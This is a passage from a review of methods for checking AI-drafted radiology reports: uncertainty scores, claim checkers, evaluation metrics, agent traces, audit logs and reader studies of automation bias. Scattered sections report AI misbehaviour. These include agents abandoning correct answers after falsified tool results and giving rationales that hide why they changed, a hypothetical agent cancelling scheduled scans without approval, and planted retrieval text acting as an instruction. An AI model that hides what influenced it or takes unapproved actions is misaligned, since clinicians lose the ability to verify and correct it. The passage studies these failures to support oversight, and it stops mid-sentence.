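If seven of ten drafts report a pneumothorax and three do not, H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. With two groups, H is highest when the drafts split evenly, at 0.69. If all ten report a pneumothorax, H is zero.

The entropy H is also zero if all ten drafts mistake the same skin fold for the edge of the lung, because entropy measures whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. Invented comparisons are especially likely to recur. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained without the patients' earlier scans systematically wrote comparisons even for patients who had no earlier scans, so ten drafts could all contain "unchanged since the earlier film".

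In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) tested resampling on whole reports. For each film, a drafting model wrote one report at a low temperature and ten at a higher one. GPT-4 counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report, and the program flagged sentences whose support fell below a threshold. The researchers used 300 reports to set the threshold and another 208 to test two drafting models.

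| Result | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences flagged | 147 of 522 (28%) | 153 of 644 (24%) |
| True sentences flagged | 54 of 906 (6%) | 61 of 711 (9%) |
| Flags that were right | 73% | 71% |

A radiologist who checked only MedVersa's 201 flagged sentences would find 147 false ones, twice as many as in 201 sentences picked at random. But 31% of the unflagged sentences were also false, not much less than the 37% for all sentences. The method did worst on the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax, where it flagged 9 of MedVersa's 72 false sentences and 7 true ones. These pleura counts correct for two swapped column headings in the appendix.

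GPT-4 also decided which sentences were false by comparing them with the radiologist's report. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 in both roles may have inflated the results. RadFlag counts a negative sentence as supported unless another draft contradicts it, because radiologists often leave normal findings unstated. "There is no consolidation" would therefore count as fully supported even if ten other drafts never mentioned consolidation.

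Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, had GPT-4o answer 706 questions about single images 15 times each. They then discarded the questions whose answers varied too much. Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the remaining 334.

Most of this gain came from dropping difficult kinds of question. The filter kept nearly all the questions about the type of scan, which are easy, but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. Keeping the same number from each category at random would have given an accuracy of about 69%. With GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 of the abnormality questions, but the model's consistent answers to these were no more likely to be correct: it got 9.7% of them right, compared with 12.8% of all 125. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones are more accurate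 but can also repeat their mistakes.

The cut-off was also more lenient than it looks. Wienholt and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so the split of seven to three scores 0.27 instead of the 0.61 it would score with natural logarithms, which puts it under their stricter limit of 0.3. A model could give one answer nine times and a contradictory one six times and still pass, with a score of 0.29. The 15 answers and the comparisons between them cost about $0.72 per question, and a report contains many claims that would each need checking.

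*CogRad* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation, in which a small component of the drafting model scores each sentence. If any sentence scores below 0.5, the model rewrites the whole report, up to twice. This may improve the draft, but a radiologist who receives only the final version cannot tell which sentences were doubtful.

### Testing one claim at a time

A checker splits the draft into claims and tests each against other evidence. A general-purpose language model is a poor choice of checker, according to *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025), because it also hallucinates and may not compare the text with the patient's image. Developers have instead used measuring tools, image classifiers and other reports.

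Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *FactCheXcker*, which checks measurements in draft reports, and tested it on breathing tubes. The tip of the tube should lie 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. If a draft puts the tip 6 cm above the carina, a language model turns this into a request to measure the distance and writes a short program to do so. The program uses one network to confirm that a tube is present and another to locate the tip and the carina, then converts the distance from pixels to centimetres. A language model then corrects the sentence in the draft. Because the language model was unreliable at comparing a number with a limit, the researchers used a fixed rule to judge the tube's position.

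FactCheXcker reduced the average measurement error across 11 drafting models from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm, although the error rose for one model. It edits a draft only if the draft mentions a tube. When the researchers ran it on every film, it missed fewer tubes, but its precision dropped significantly. A corrected number is also no easier for the radiologist to verify than the original. Displaying the two points the network found would help, because the radiologist could see whether they were on the tube's tip and the carina.

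A tool can also report a range for a measurement. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) gave a report-writing model calibrated intervals for the volumes of brain tumours. A radiologist rated how well the hedging in the text matched the width of the intervals, and the rating rose from 2.1 to 4.6, though in only ten cases. If the emergency patient's draft gave a range of 7 to 11 mm for the nodule, the radiologist would know to measure it again.

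*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checks draft reports against a classifier with 14 labels. A program looks up each claim in the classifier's results, and a language model rewrites the report to match. On 4,145 films, the F1 score of MedGemma's reports, a combined measure of correct and missed labels, rose from 23.0% to 49.4%. Much of this gain came from normal films. The share of these that the reports correctly described as having no finding rose from 14.5% to 67.2%.

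The checker removed hundreds of false alarms for pneumothorax, which raised the share of MedGemma's reports of a pneumothorax that were right from 8.5% to 34.9%. But it also removed correct findings, and of the 101 films that showed a pneumothorax, the number whose reports mentioned it fell from 32 to 15. If the software had flagged the disagreements without rewriting the report, the radiologist could have looked at the film in each case.

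A checker of this kind can test only what its classifier covers, which excludes sizes and comparisons. In Guo and colleagues' example, the program could not determine whether there was a chest tube or which side it was on, so those claims went unchecked. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) describes a checker that extracts only positive claims, so it would skip "no consolidation". It also flags a true claim if hiding the relevant part of the image makes no difference. This might happen if the model inferred a real pneumothorax from a chest drain.

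Other checkers compare a statement with the patient's report and a cited reference text. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, found that a checker can pass the usual tests without using the patient's report, because these tests remove or replace the citation but leave the report unchanged. Checkers trained without contradicted examples passed these tests but accepted 83% of AI-written statements that the patient's report contradicted. Training that included contradicted examples, such as the same statement paired with another patient's report, cut this to 24%. These checkers need a finished report, which a new film does not have, so in a draft they could at most test statements about an earlier examination.

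All these checks are weaker if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that drafted the report. Suppose the drafting model makes 100 false claims. A checker that independently misjudges 10% of claims would let 10 of them through. If the checker had learned half of the drafting model's mistakes from the same data, it would let through those 50 plus 10% of the rest, or 55 in all. Both models could learn the same mistake if, for example, they were trained on reports by radiologists who rarely mentioned old rib fractures.

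FactCheXcker's tube detector was trained on MIMIC-CXR reports, as were MedVersa and RaDialog, two of the models it checks. The network that locates the tube tip and the carina was trained on private images from 22 hospitals, so its errors are more likely to be independent of those models' errors. Heiman and colleagues did not measure the effect of this difference in training data. *PROVE* (2026) gives some evidence from a more extreme case, in which the same model answers questions about medical images and checks the answers. The checks separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.726, 0.095 lower than when a different model did the checking.

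### What the scores for draft reports measure

To set thresholds and compare models, researchers need to know which drafts are wrong. They often rely on automatic scores that compare a draft with the radiologist's report. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compared 14 versions of such scores with radiologists' judgements. MedGemma wrote ten drafts for each of 97 patients, and two radiologists assessed all 970 drafts against the images. A draft was acceptable if it was right about every finding that mattered for the patient's care, and 39.4% met this standard.

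| Score | What it counts | Correlation with the radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared sequences of words | 0.27 |
| CheXbert F1 | Findings from a fixed list that both reports call present | −0.13 |
| RadGraph F1 | Shared findings and body parts, and the relations between them | 0.37 |
| GREEN | Matching findings, set against clinically significant errors | 0.70 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the radiologist wrote "small right pneumothorax" and the draft says "small left pneumothorax". Ignoring the relations between terms, two of the three terms match, so P, R and F1 are all 0.67. F1 would be the same if the draft had the correct side but the wrong word for the size.

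*GREEN* (2024) has a language model sort errors into six types and decide whether each is clinically significant. The score is the number of matching findings divided by the total of matching findings and significant errors, so a draft with three matches and one significant error gets 0.75. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reports that GREEN often fails to separate significant errors from minor variations, and that other language-model judges have similar problems. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. They also undercounted missing findings when there were several, which makes the worst drafts look better than they are.

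*RadMatch* compares reports finding by finding. On one set of chest reports, its error counts agreed with radiologists' counts at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement was 0.63 for GREEN and 0.81 between experts. On a harder set, RadMatch's agreement was 0.52. For body CT, its agreement on significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.40 between experts.

Good agreement on average still doesn't help a radiologist much in judging a particular draft. The correlations in the table are between averages over ten drafts of the same film, so the 0.70 for GREEN may largely reflect which films are difficult rather than which drafts are wrong. An average of 0.9 over 100 drafts could mean that every draft is slightly flawed, or that 90 are perfect and 10 are useless. The software also cannot calculate any of these scores for a new film, because they compare the draft with the radiologist's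 report, which doesn't exist yet.

The original report against which a draft is scored can also be wrong. The two radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 original reports by the same standard they applied to the drafts. If the original omitted a real nodule, an automatic score would penalise a draft that mentioned it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a version of GREEN to decide which sentences were correct, so their model learned to predict agreement with a written report, which may not match the patient's actual condition.

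The same gap affects statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many alternative drafts to show so that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. Kontogeorgis and colleagues set two such methods to a 70% probability, using CheXbert F1 to define "acceptable". By the radiologists' standard, one method reached 67% to 68% with about five drafts per patient. The other reached 75% to 76%, but showed nearly all ten drafts. With either method, the radiologist would still have to work out which draft was acceptable.

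### Priorities without grounds

For the emergency patient's draft, these methods could give a radiologist reasons to check some sentences first, but each sentence could also contain an error that raises no flag:

| Sentence | Possible reason to check it first | Error that would raise no flag |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small right-sided pneumothorax. | Three of ten drafts omit it | Every draft mistakes the same skin fold |
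| There is no consolidation. | Some drafts report consolidation | Every draft overlooks the same pneumonia |
| There is a 9 mm nodule. | A measuring tool gives 12 mm | The tool measures the same nipple shadow |
| Unchanged since the earlier film. | The earlier report mentions no nodule | Every draft repeats a stock phrase |

RadFlag doubled the yield of false sentences, which suggests that flags are useful for deciding which sentences to check first when time is short. Skimming the unflagged sentences would save more time, but it is not safe when almost a third of them are false. A hospital would have to measure what share of unflagged sentences are false for its own model and patients before letting radiologists check them less carefully.

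A radiologist can act on an entropy of 0.61 beside the pneumothorax finding by looking at the film again, but the score doesn't show where the edge of the lung is, or whether the drafts disagree because of a skin fold, a faint line or a poor exposure. Because it gives the radiologist no reasons to interpret, it meets only part of the AMA's test for an explanation.

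## Records of what an agent did

An agent calls separate programs to classify, outline and measure, and the software can store every call with its result. This record, called the trace, can give a radiologist more to check than an uncertainty score. The radiologist could open the outline used to measure "9 mm" or the earlier film used to judge a finding "unchanged". This makes parts of the draft easier to verify, although an agent can still pass on a wrong result or write a conclusion that its results don't support.

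### One run of MedRAX

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for chest X-rays whose code is public. A language model, GPT-4o in the published version, receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes a thought about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps. It stops when it can answer, needs to ask the user something, or runs out of time. After each round, the program stores the thought, the tool and the result in its memory.

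The tools are also models. A classifier returns a probability for each of 18 findings, and MAIRA-2, the report-writing model, marks the region of the film that a phrase describes. Other tools outline organs, answer questions about the film or write a whole report.

In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to locate the main disease on a film, then to outline the lung that is more affected:

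| Step | What the agent wrote or requested | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Diagnose the disease first | Nothing |
| Classifier | Scores for the film | Effusion (fluid around the lung) 95%, atelectasis (partial collapse) 86%, and others |
| Next plan | Effusion is the most probable, so locate it | Nothing |
| Locating tool | "Pleural effusion" | A box at the lower left of the image |
| First answer | There are clear signs of effusion | The film with the box drawn on it |
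| Segmentation tool | The right lung, because the box lies there | An outline of the right lung |
| Second answer | The effusion is mostly in the right lung | The film with the lung outlined |

The trace contains details that the answers leave out. The classifier gave atelectasis 86%, but neither answer mentions it. Leaving it out is reasonable when the user asks for the main disease, but in a draft report it could be an omission, which a radiologist could spot by comparing the text with the scores. The trace also shows that the last outline covers the whole right lung, so it does not mark the fluid and cannot confirm the effusion.

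The user interface shows only the tools' outputs and the answers, not the model's written reasoning. Radiologists lose little by this, since that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But they would also want to see each tool's input, because a correct measurement is useless if it was taken from the wrong film.

### What a radiologist could open

MedRAX works on films that a user uploads. Bluethgen and colleagues describe agents that also search the hospital's archive and look up guidelines. Suppose an agent with those extra tools drafted the report on the emergency patient and added a recommendation about the nodule. Its trace might contain these five calls, with invented values:

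| Tool call | Stored input | Stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Archive search | Patient number, "chest film" | One film from 14 months ago, with its report |
| Classifier | Today's film | Pneumothorax 0.91, consolidation 0.04, nodule 0.88 |
| Segmentation | Today's film, the nodule | An outline 9 mm across |
| Segmentation | The earlier film, the same nodule | An outline 9 mm across |
| Guideline search | "Follow-up of a 9 mm nodule" | A passage and its source |

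These results are again structured, like those of the earlier classifiers. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rates measurements and outlines as more directly verifiable than retrieved text or an agent's actions in an image viewer. A radiologist can usually see whether an outline follows the edge of a nodule. With the earlier and current outlines both on the screen, the radiologist can also check a finding of "unchanged" without having to find the earlier film and the nodule on it.

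A physician still has to search both lungs to verify "no consolidation", because the classifier's score of 0.04 for consolidation doesn't show that this patient's lungs are clear.

If the trace shows that the archive search returned nothing, "unchanged" has no basis.

### Wrong results that the agent passes on

An agent can choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong settings or images, or accept a flawed outline. It can also misread a failure, as in Bluethgen and colleagues' example of an agent that takes the output of a failed CT tool to mean "no nodules". The draft would then contain the same sentence as it would for a clear lung.

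In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested how agents respond to a false result. Four Claude models each answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. The researchers then offered them an image-analysis tool that returned the opposite of the truth, and asked the questions again. Haiku 4.5 changed 83.3% of its initially correct answers, Sonnet 4.6 changed 42.9%, Sonnet 5 changed 20.0% and Opus 5 changed 7.7%. Sonnet 5 often didn't call the tool, but when it did, it changed 37.5% of its correct answers.

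The models accepted the same false finding far more often when the prompt presented it as a radiologist's opinion. All four then abandoned between 76.9% and 88.9% of their correct answers. This matters for an agent that reads earlier reports, but the pilot can't show how such an agent would behave. The agent would receive a radiologist's report through a tool, and Roy and colleagues didn't test that combination because they changed the supposed author and the means of delivery together. The percentages are also rough, since each is based on 13 to 18 questions and Opus 5's 7.7% is a single case.

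Developers already tell agents to be sceptical of their tools. According to *EATS* (2026), MedRAX's standing instructions are to rely on its own reading of the image, treat tools as complementary evidence and assess their output critically. When Roy and colleagues added an instruction to verify findings against the image, Haiku 4.5 still gave up half of its correct answers. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its classifier and segmentation tool give conflicting results. A radiologist should therefore be able to see such a conflict, even if the agent has already decided which result to accept.

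### Conclusions that do not follow from the results

The false tool often failed to mislead Opus 5, partly because tool results in general had little effect on its answers. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the truth or the opposite. This protects against a bad tool, but it also means that a tool result in the trace may not have influenced the conclusion recorded with it.

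*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines a related failure, "silent tool-output override", in agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator. An override is easy to recognise when the calculator returns 42 and the agent answers 45, but harder to recognise in a radiology report, where a score of 0.55 for pneumonia might reasonably lead to "possible pneumonia" or to no mention of it.

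An agent's account is an unreliable record of what happened. When the Claude models switched to a wrong answer, their rationales almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape. After reading the false opinion, it described overexpanded lungs and the loss of that shape. A radiologist who read only the second rationale would see a confident description of the film. The reversal would be obvious if the trace also stored the first answer, which is a good reason to have an agent record a reading before it calls its tools.

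Conclusions can also change as text passes from one step to the next. In an example from Bluethgen and colleagues, a radiologist reports a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for another CT in 3 to 6 months. One agent shortens this to "12 mm ground-glass nodule", and the interval becomes 6 to 12 months. A second agent writes "12 mm pulmonary opacity", which leads to no clear recommendation. Both agents keep the measurement, so a radiologist who checked only the 12 mm would miss the lost detail. Bluethgen and colleagues suggest checking at each step that the text still includes every relevant characteristic of the nodule.

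### Five steps at 97%

If each of the five tool calls in the invented run succeeds 97% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

> 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.859

or about 86%. Roughly one run in seven would contain at least one failure. With ten such steps, the figure would be 74%.

Assuming that the tools fail independently is a simplification, because a poor film can cause the classifier and both segmentation steps to fail together. If all five tools failed on the same 3% of patients, every step would succeed in the other 97%. If each tool failed on a different 3%, the failures would affect 15% of patients, and every step would succeed in only 85% of runs. The actual success rate could be anywhere between 85% and 97%, so a hospital would have to measure it on whole runs.

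One failure can also cause another. If the archive search returns another patient's film, the segmentation tool may outline a rib as the "same nodule", and the comparison will be wrong too. A tool that is 97% reliable on the right film may be much less reliable on the wrong one.

The chance that the report is correct may be higher than 86%, because the agent might notice a failed step and repeat it, or lower, because it might draw a wrong conclusion from five correct results.

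*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) examined whether faults in medical vision agents are linked, using 344 images from 206 patients. The researchers measured the share of answers that were wrong but stayed the same on repetition. Under one family of faults, called injection, this share rose from 6% to 29% when a model answered in a single step, from 5% to 38% for an agent that retrieved evidence using the full image, and from 5% to 44% for an agent that started from a crop. The increase was 1.4 to 1.7 times as large for the agents as for the single-step model. Another family, corruption, did not have this effect, so a hospital can't apply one correction for linked faults to every kind of error.

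### Sources that do not support the claim

Agents usually find guidelines by retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer, and the software can attach the passages as sources.

A citation produced this way shows that the program retrieved the passage. The model may still have written the sentence from memory or misread the passage. Bluethgen and colleagues also list an agent that cites a nonexistent guideline. A physician can discover this immediately if the citation links to a stored document, but has to search for the guideline if the citation is only a name in the text.

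A real guideline may be harder to judge than an invented one, because it can exist and still not apply to the patient. Suppose the agent recommends a CT in six months and cites a passage about 9 mm nodules. The passage might concern solid nodules found on CT in people without cancer. Even if the agent quoted it correctly, a radiologist would have to read the passage to check whether it covers a nodule seen on a plain film, and read the patient's history to check whether this patient has ever had cancer.

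Bluethgen and colleagues also warn that someone who gains access to the collection could plant text that the model treats as an instruction. The trace would at least preserve the planted text for an investigator to find.

### Agreement from a shared source

Agreement among several models can be less reliable as a second opinion when they all read the same evidence. If three models each erred independently on 10% of questions, all three would err together on 0.1%. If the shared evidence misled all three on 5% of questions, they would err together at least fifty times as often.

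In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) studied such agreement using 34 language models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, once from the question alone and once with an evidence report. An agentic pipeline searched a curated radiology knowledge base and wrote one report per question, which all the models received.

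| Measure | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of models behind the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were correct | 74% | 81% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was correct | 153 | 149 |

On average, more models answered correctly, largely because the weaker ones improved. Gemma-3-4B rose from 51% to 71%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 85% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. Agreement among the models also grew, but their most common answer was correct slightly less often. On 11 questions, the models agreed more than before on a wrong answer.

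Agreement among the models was still informative. With the report, a median of 97% of models chose the most popular answer when it was correct, and 59% when it was wrong, so a physician would be right to distrust a split vote. But strong agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. On three questions with the report, at least 80% of the models agreed while fewer than 40% were correct. Without the report, this happened on one question.

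The study compared one shared report with no report, so it can't show how much of the extra agreement came from sharing a source. A third condition, in which each model searched for its own evidence, would separate the benefit of better information from the effect of the models reading the same text. The study also tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from interpreting a patient's scan.

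An agent's tools can share training data even when the agent retrieves nothing. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes a chest X-ray agent that has six diagnostic tools and is instructed to treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Like automated checks of a draft, this works only for errors that the tools do not share. In MedRAX, the classifier and MAIRA-2 were both trained on films from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, so a high score from the classifier and a matching box from MAIRA-2 in the trace may not be independent evidence.

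### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Most tests of agents score only the final answer. MedRAX answered 63.1% of 2,500 six-choice questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone. The higher score is evidence that the tools helped, but it doesn't show whether the steps MedRAX took were sound.

*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) scores the evidence too. The agent operates real viewing software, searches a complete scan and submits an answer along with supporting details, such as the slice and the coordinates of the lesion. A program compares these with annotations that the agent has not seen. For the stricter score, an answer earns nothing unless the evidence is also correct. These are the radiology results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the model with the best average on the stricter score:

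| Task | Answer alone | Answer with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of brain tumour on MRI | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lung cancer on PET/CT | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Response to treatment between two brain MRI scans | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The agent did well when the lesion was large and obvious. It did worst at comparing two scans, the task most like checking a claim that a finding is "unchanged". Some failures may be due more to badly completed evidence fields than to a wrong reading, and newer models may do better. Still, in the lung cases, the agent's pointers would usually not have led a radiologist to the right evidence.

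Giving the agent a program that outlines structures automatically raised its stricter score on lung cancer from 0.14 to 0.22, but operations with several dependent steps remained unreliable. In 10 runs of one case that required aligning two scans, the agent completed the expected sequence only 3 times.

The traces showed some of the causes. In one lung case, an early outline was close to the true lesion, but the agent discarded it. It then placed a point in the wrong spot, had the tool outline whatever was there, and treated the outline as confirmation. In another case, the agent requested an alignment based on one type of MRI image, but the software applied one based on another type. The final rationale cited images that did not match those on the screen.

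In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for chest CT that starts from a draft report by another model, CT-Chat, and uses ten tools to check it against a list of nine categories. As it works, the agent keeps a scratchpad that links each finding to the tool results behind it. Its F1 score, averaged over 18 conditions, was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's. The reported relative gain of 35.4% implies a rise from only about 16% to 22%, so reports can come with an inspectable record and still often be wrong.

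RadAgent also uses CT-Chat to answer questions while it checks CT-Chat's draft. If CT-Chat confirms a nodule that it reported in the draft, the scratchpad will hold two matching entries from the same model.

The researchers then added a false hint to the request for 1,000 scans, such as a remark that the scan showed calcified arteries. RadAgent kept 83.7% of its originally correct conclusions, and CT-Chat kept 58.9%. When a hint changed RadAgent's conclusion, the report or trace included an acknowledgment of the hint's influence only 37% of the time. CT-Chat's reports never contained one, though a model that writes only a report has less opportunity to include it. For most of RadAgent's changed conclusions, a radiologist who read the whole trace would not have learned that the hint was the reason.

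### Making a trace usable during a case

A complete trace may be too long to read. The published example traces for MedOpenClaw, the viewing system, are compressed from longer logs. If an agent made 30 calls and a radiologist spent 10 seconds on each, reading the trace would take five minutes, and the radiologist would still have to examine the scan.

One remedy is a short summary with links to the raw results. RadAgent's scratchpad is a step towards this. For the emergency patient, clicking "9 mm" would open the outline on the film, and clicking "unchanged" would open both films with their dates. Each link must open the tool's output itself, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. The display should also flag failed tools and conflicting results, which a radiologist would otherwise have to find in the log.

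A developer can also make the agent stop for approval. Bluethgen and colleagues propose a lung screening workflow in which a tool detects nodules and a radiologist reviews them before the agent assigns a risk category and drafts the report. They also propose an agent that detects a new tube on a film and prompts the radiologist to decide whether to include it in the report, noting that the film from two days earlier did not show one.

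Stops are most useful right after the agent produces a result that later steps depend on. In the invented run, the agent could ask the radiologist to confirm the earlier film, and then the two outlines. An error caught at either stop would not reach the comparison or the recommendation. Stopping after every call could catch more errors, but radiologists might start approving without looking. They would also need to see the outline to verify a result such as "nodule, 9 mm."

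Some actions need human approval before an agent takes them, even when its draft report is easy to correct. A radiologist can delete a wrong sentence before signing, but by the time someone notices that an agent cancelled a scan, the patient may already have missed it. Bluethgen and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that cancels scheduled examinations to save time, and they recommend human confirmation for critical steps. In its October framework, the AMA likewise asks hospitals to decide what an agent is allowed to do before they use it.

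### Logs for an investigator

An investigator who examines a missed cancer months later needs far more information than the radiologist did. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents in general, records the model, the original request, the prompt the model received, every tool's input and output, changes in the surrounding system and the final response. MedOpenClaw also stores the state of the viewer after each action, so an investigator can see which images the agent had open when it answered.

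| Stored item | Use during the case | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the nodule | See whether it follows the edge | Count how often radiologists redraw it |
| Earlier film | Check the patient and date, then compare | Count how often the agent opened the wrong film |
| Tool errors | Repeat the step or read without the tool | Find the first step that failed |
| Versions of the model and tools | Little | See whether errors began after an update |
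| Full prompt and sequence of calls | Little, unless something looks wrong | Reconstruct the run |

Software can check logs that people don't have time to read. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks recorded tool calls against rules about procedure without running the agent again. A hospital could, for example, require the agent to search the archive before writing any statement about change. The rule would catch a comparison written without a search, but not a search that returned the wrong patient's film.

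*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, displays each run as a timeline and lets separate agents read the record but not alter it. These auditors also need to be checked, because, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* points out, a program may fail to extract a correct answer from a trace or overlook an agent's recovery from an error. A hospital that counted failures this way would first have to compare a sample of the program's labels with the traces.

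Most of these logs cover only the agent. Bluethgen and colleagues propose also recording radiologists' edits, which would show where they disagreed with a draft. But if a draft says "unchanged" and the radiologist leaves it in, that could mean that the radiologist compared the two films or that nobody opened the earlier one. To distinguish these cases, the hospital would also have to record which results the radiologist opened before signing, and even that would not prove the radiologist had examined them.

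## Experiments on how physicians use AI explanations

Researchers use reader studies to test whether an AI's explanations lead to better diagnoses. Physicians interpret the same cases under different conditions, and the researchers score their answers against a reference diagnosis. A hospital's logs can't replace these studies, because they can show which results a radiologist opened before signing but not whether an explanation improved the diagnosis. Some of the AI's advice in a reader study has to be wrong, because if the AI is always right, an explanation that merely makes physicians more trusting will raise their accuracy.

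### A test for useful explanations

A useful explanation raises physicians' accuracy when the AI is right without lowering it when the AI is wrong. Suppose that an AI is right in 80% of cases, and that adding an explanation raises physicians' accuracy by 5 percentage points in those cases but lowers it by 15 points in the rest. Across all cases, the change is

> 0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 15 = 4 − 3 = 1 point

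Among 1,000 patients, physicians shown the explanation would get 40 more diagnoses right where the AI was right and 30 fewer right where it was wrong. Average accuracy would rise slightly, but the explanation would fail the test because physicians would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A hospital might accept this if the 40 were cancers that physicians would otherwise have missed and the 30 were false alarms, but it couldn't claim that the explanation helps physicians verify the AI's conclusions.

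Whether the explanation helps overall also depends on the AI's accuracy. With the same 5-point gain when the AI is right and 15-point loss when it is wrong, the explanation has no net effect if the AI is right in 15/(5 + 15), or 75%, of cases. If the AI is right in only 70%, physicians do 1 point worse with the explanation than without it. The same explanation could therefore help at the hospital where a developer tested the model and do harm at another where the model makes more errors.

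Few experiments have everything needed to apply the test properly. Researchers need to give physicians the same advice with and without the explanation, and some of that advice has to be wrong. They also need physicians to read cases without AI, to measure the effect of the advice alone.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own reading, or other evidence, would have contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. A simulated system, which the radiologists believed was a new AI product, suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

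| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions but includes no unaided readings, so some of those errors might have happened anyway.

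*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were on aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, and others were on harmless variants such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch begins. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

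This qualifies the mammography result for experts, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The kind of advice may also matter. An expert can inspect a marked artery and recognise a normal variant, but a BI-RADS category does not indicate where to look.

Researchers can also overstate automation bias when they have no unaided readings for comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count would include residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

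Physicians can also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. An explanation that overcame this aversion would raise physicians' accuracy when the AI is right, but explanations must also be tested on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Boxes, heat maps and typical films

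Gaube and colleagues found that annotations on chest x-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The experiment covered only correct advice, so it doesn't show how annotations affect physicians when the advice is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The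 biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps did no harm, but they did little to help clinicians notice when a model was using the wrong parts of the X-ray.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later compared two kinds of explanation. In their experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, each diagnosed eight chest films with a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis, while others saw a typical film of the disease it suggested.

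When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those who saw typical films 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to establish a difference. With three right suggestions to each wrong one, the boxes come out ahead by

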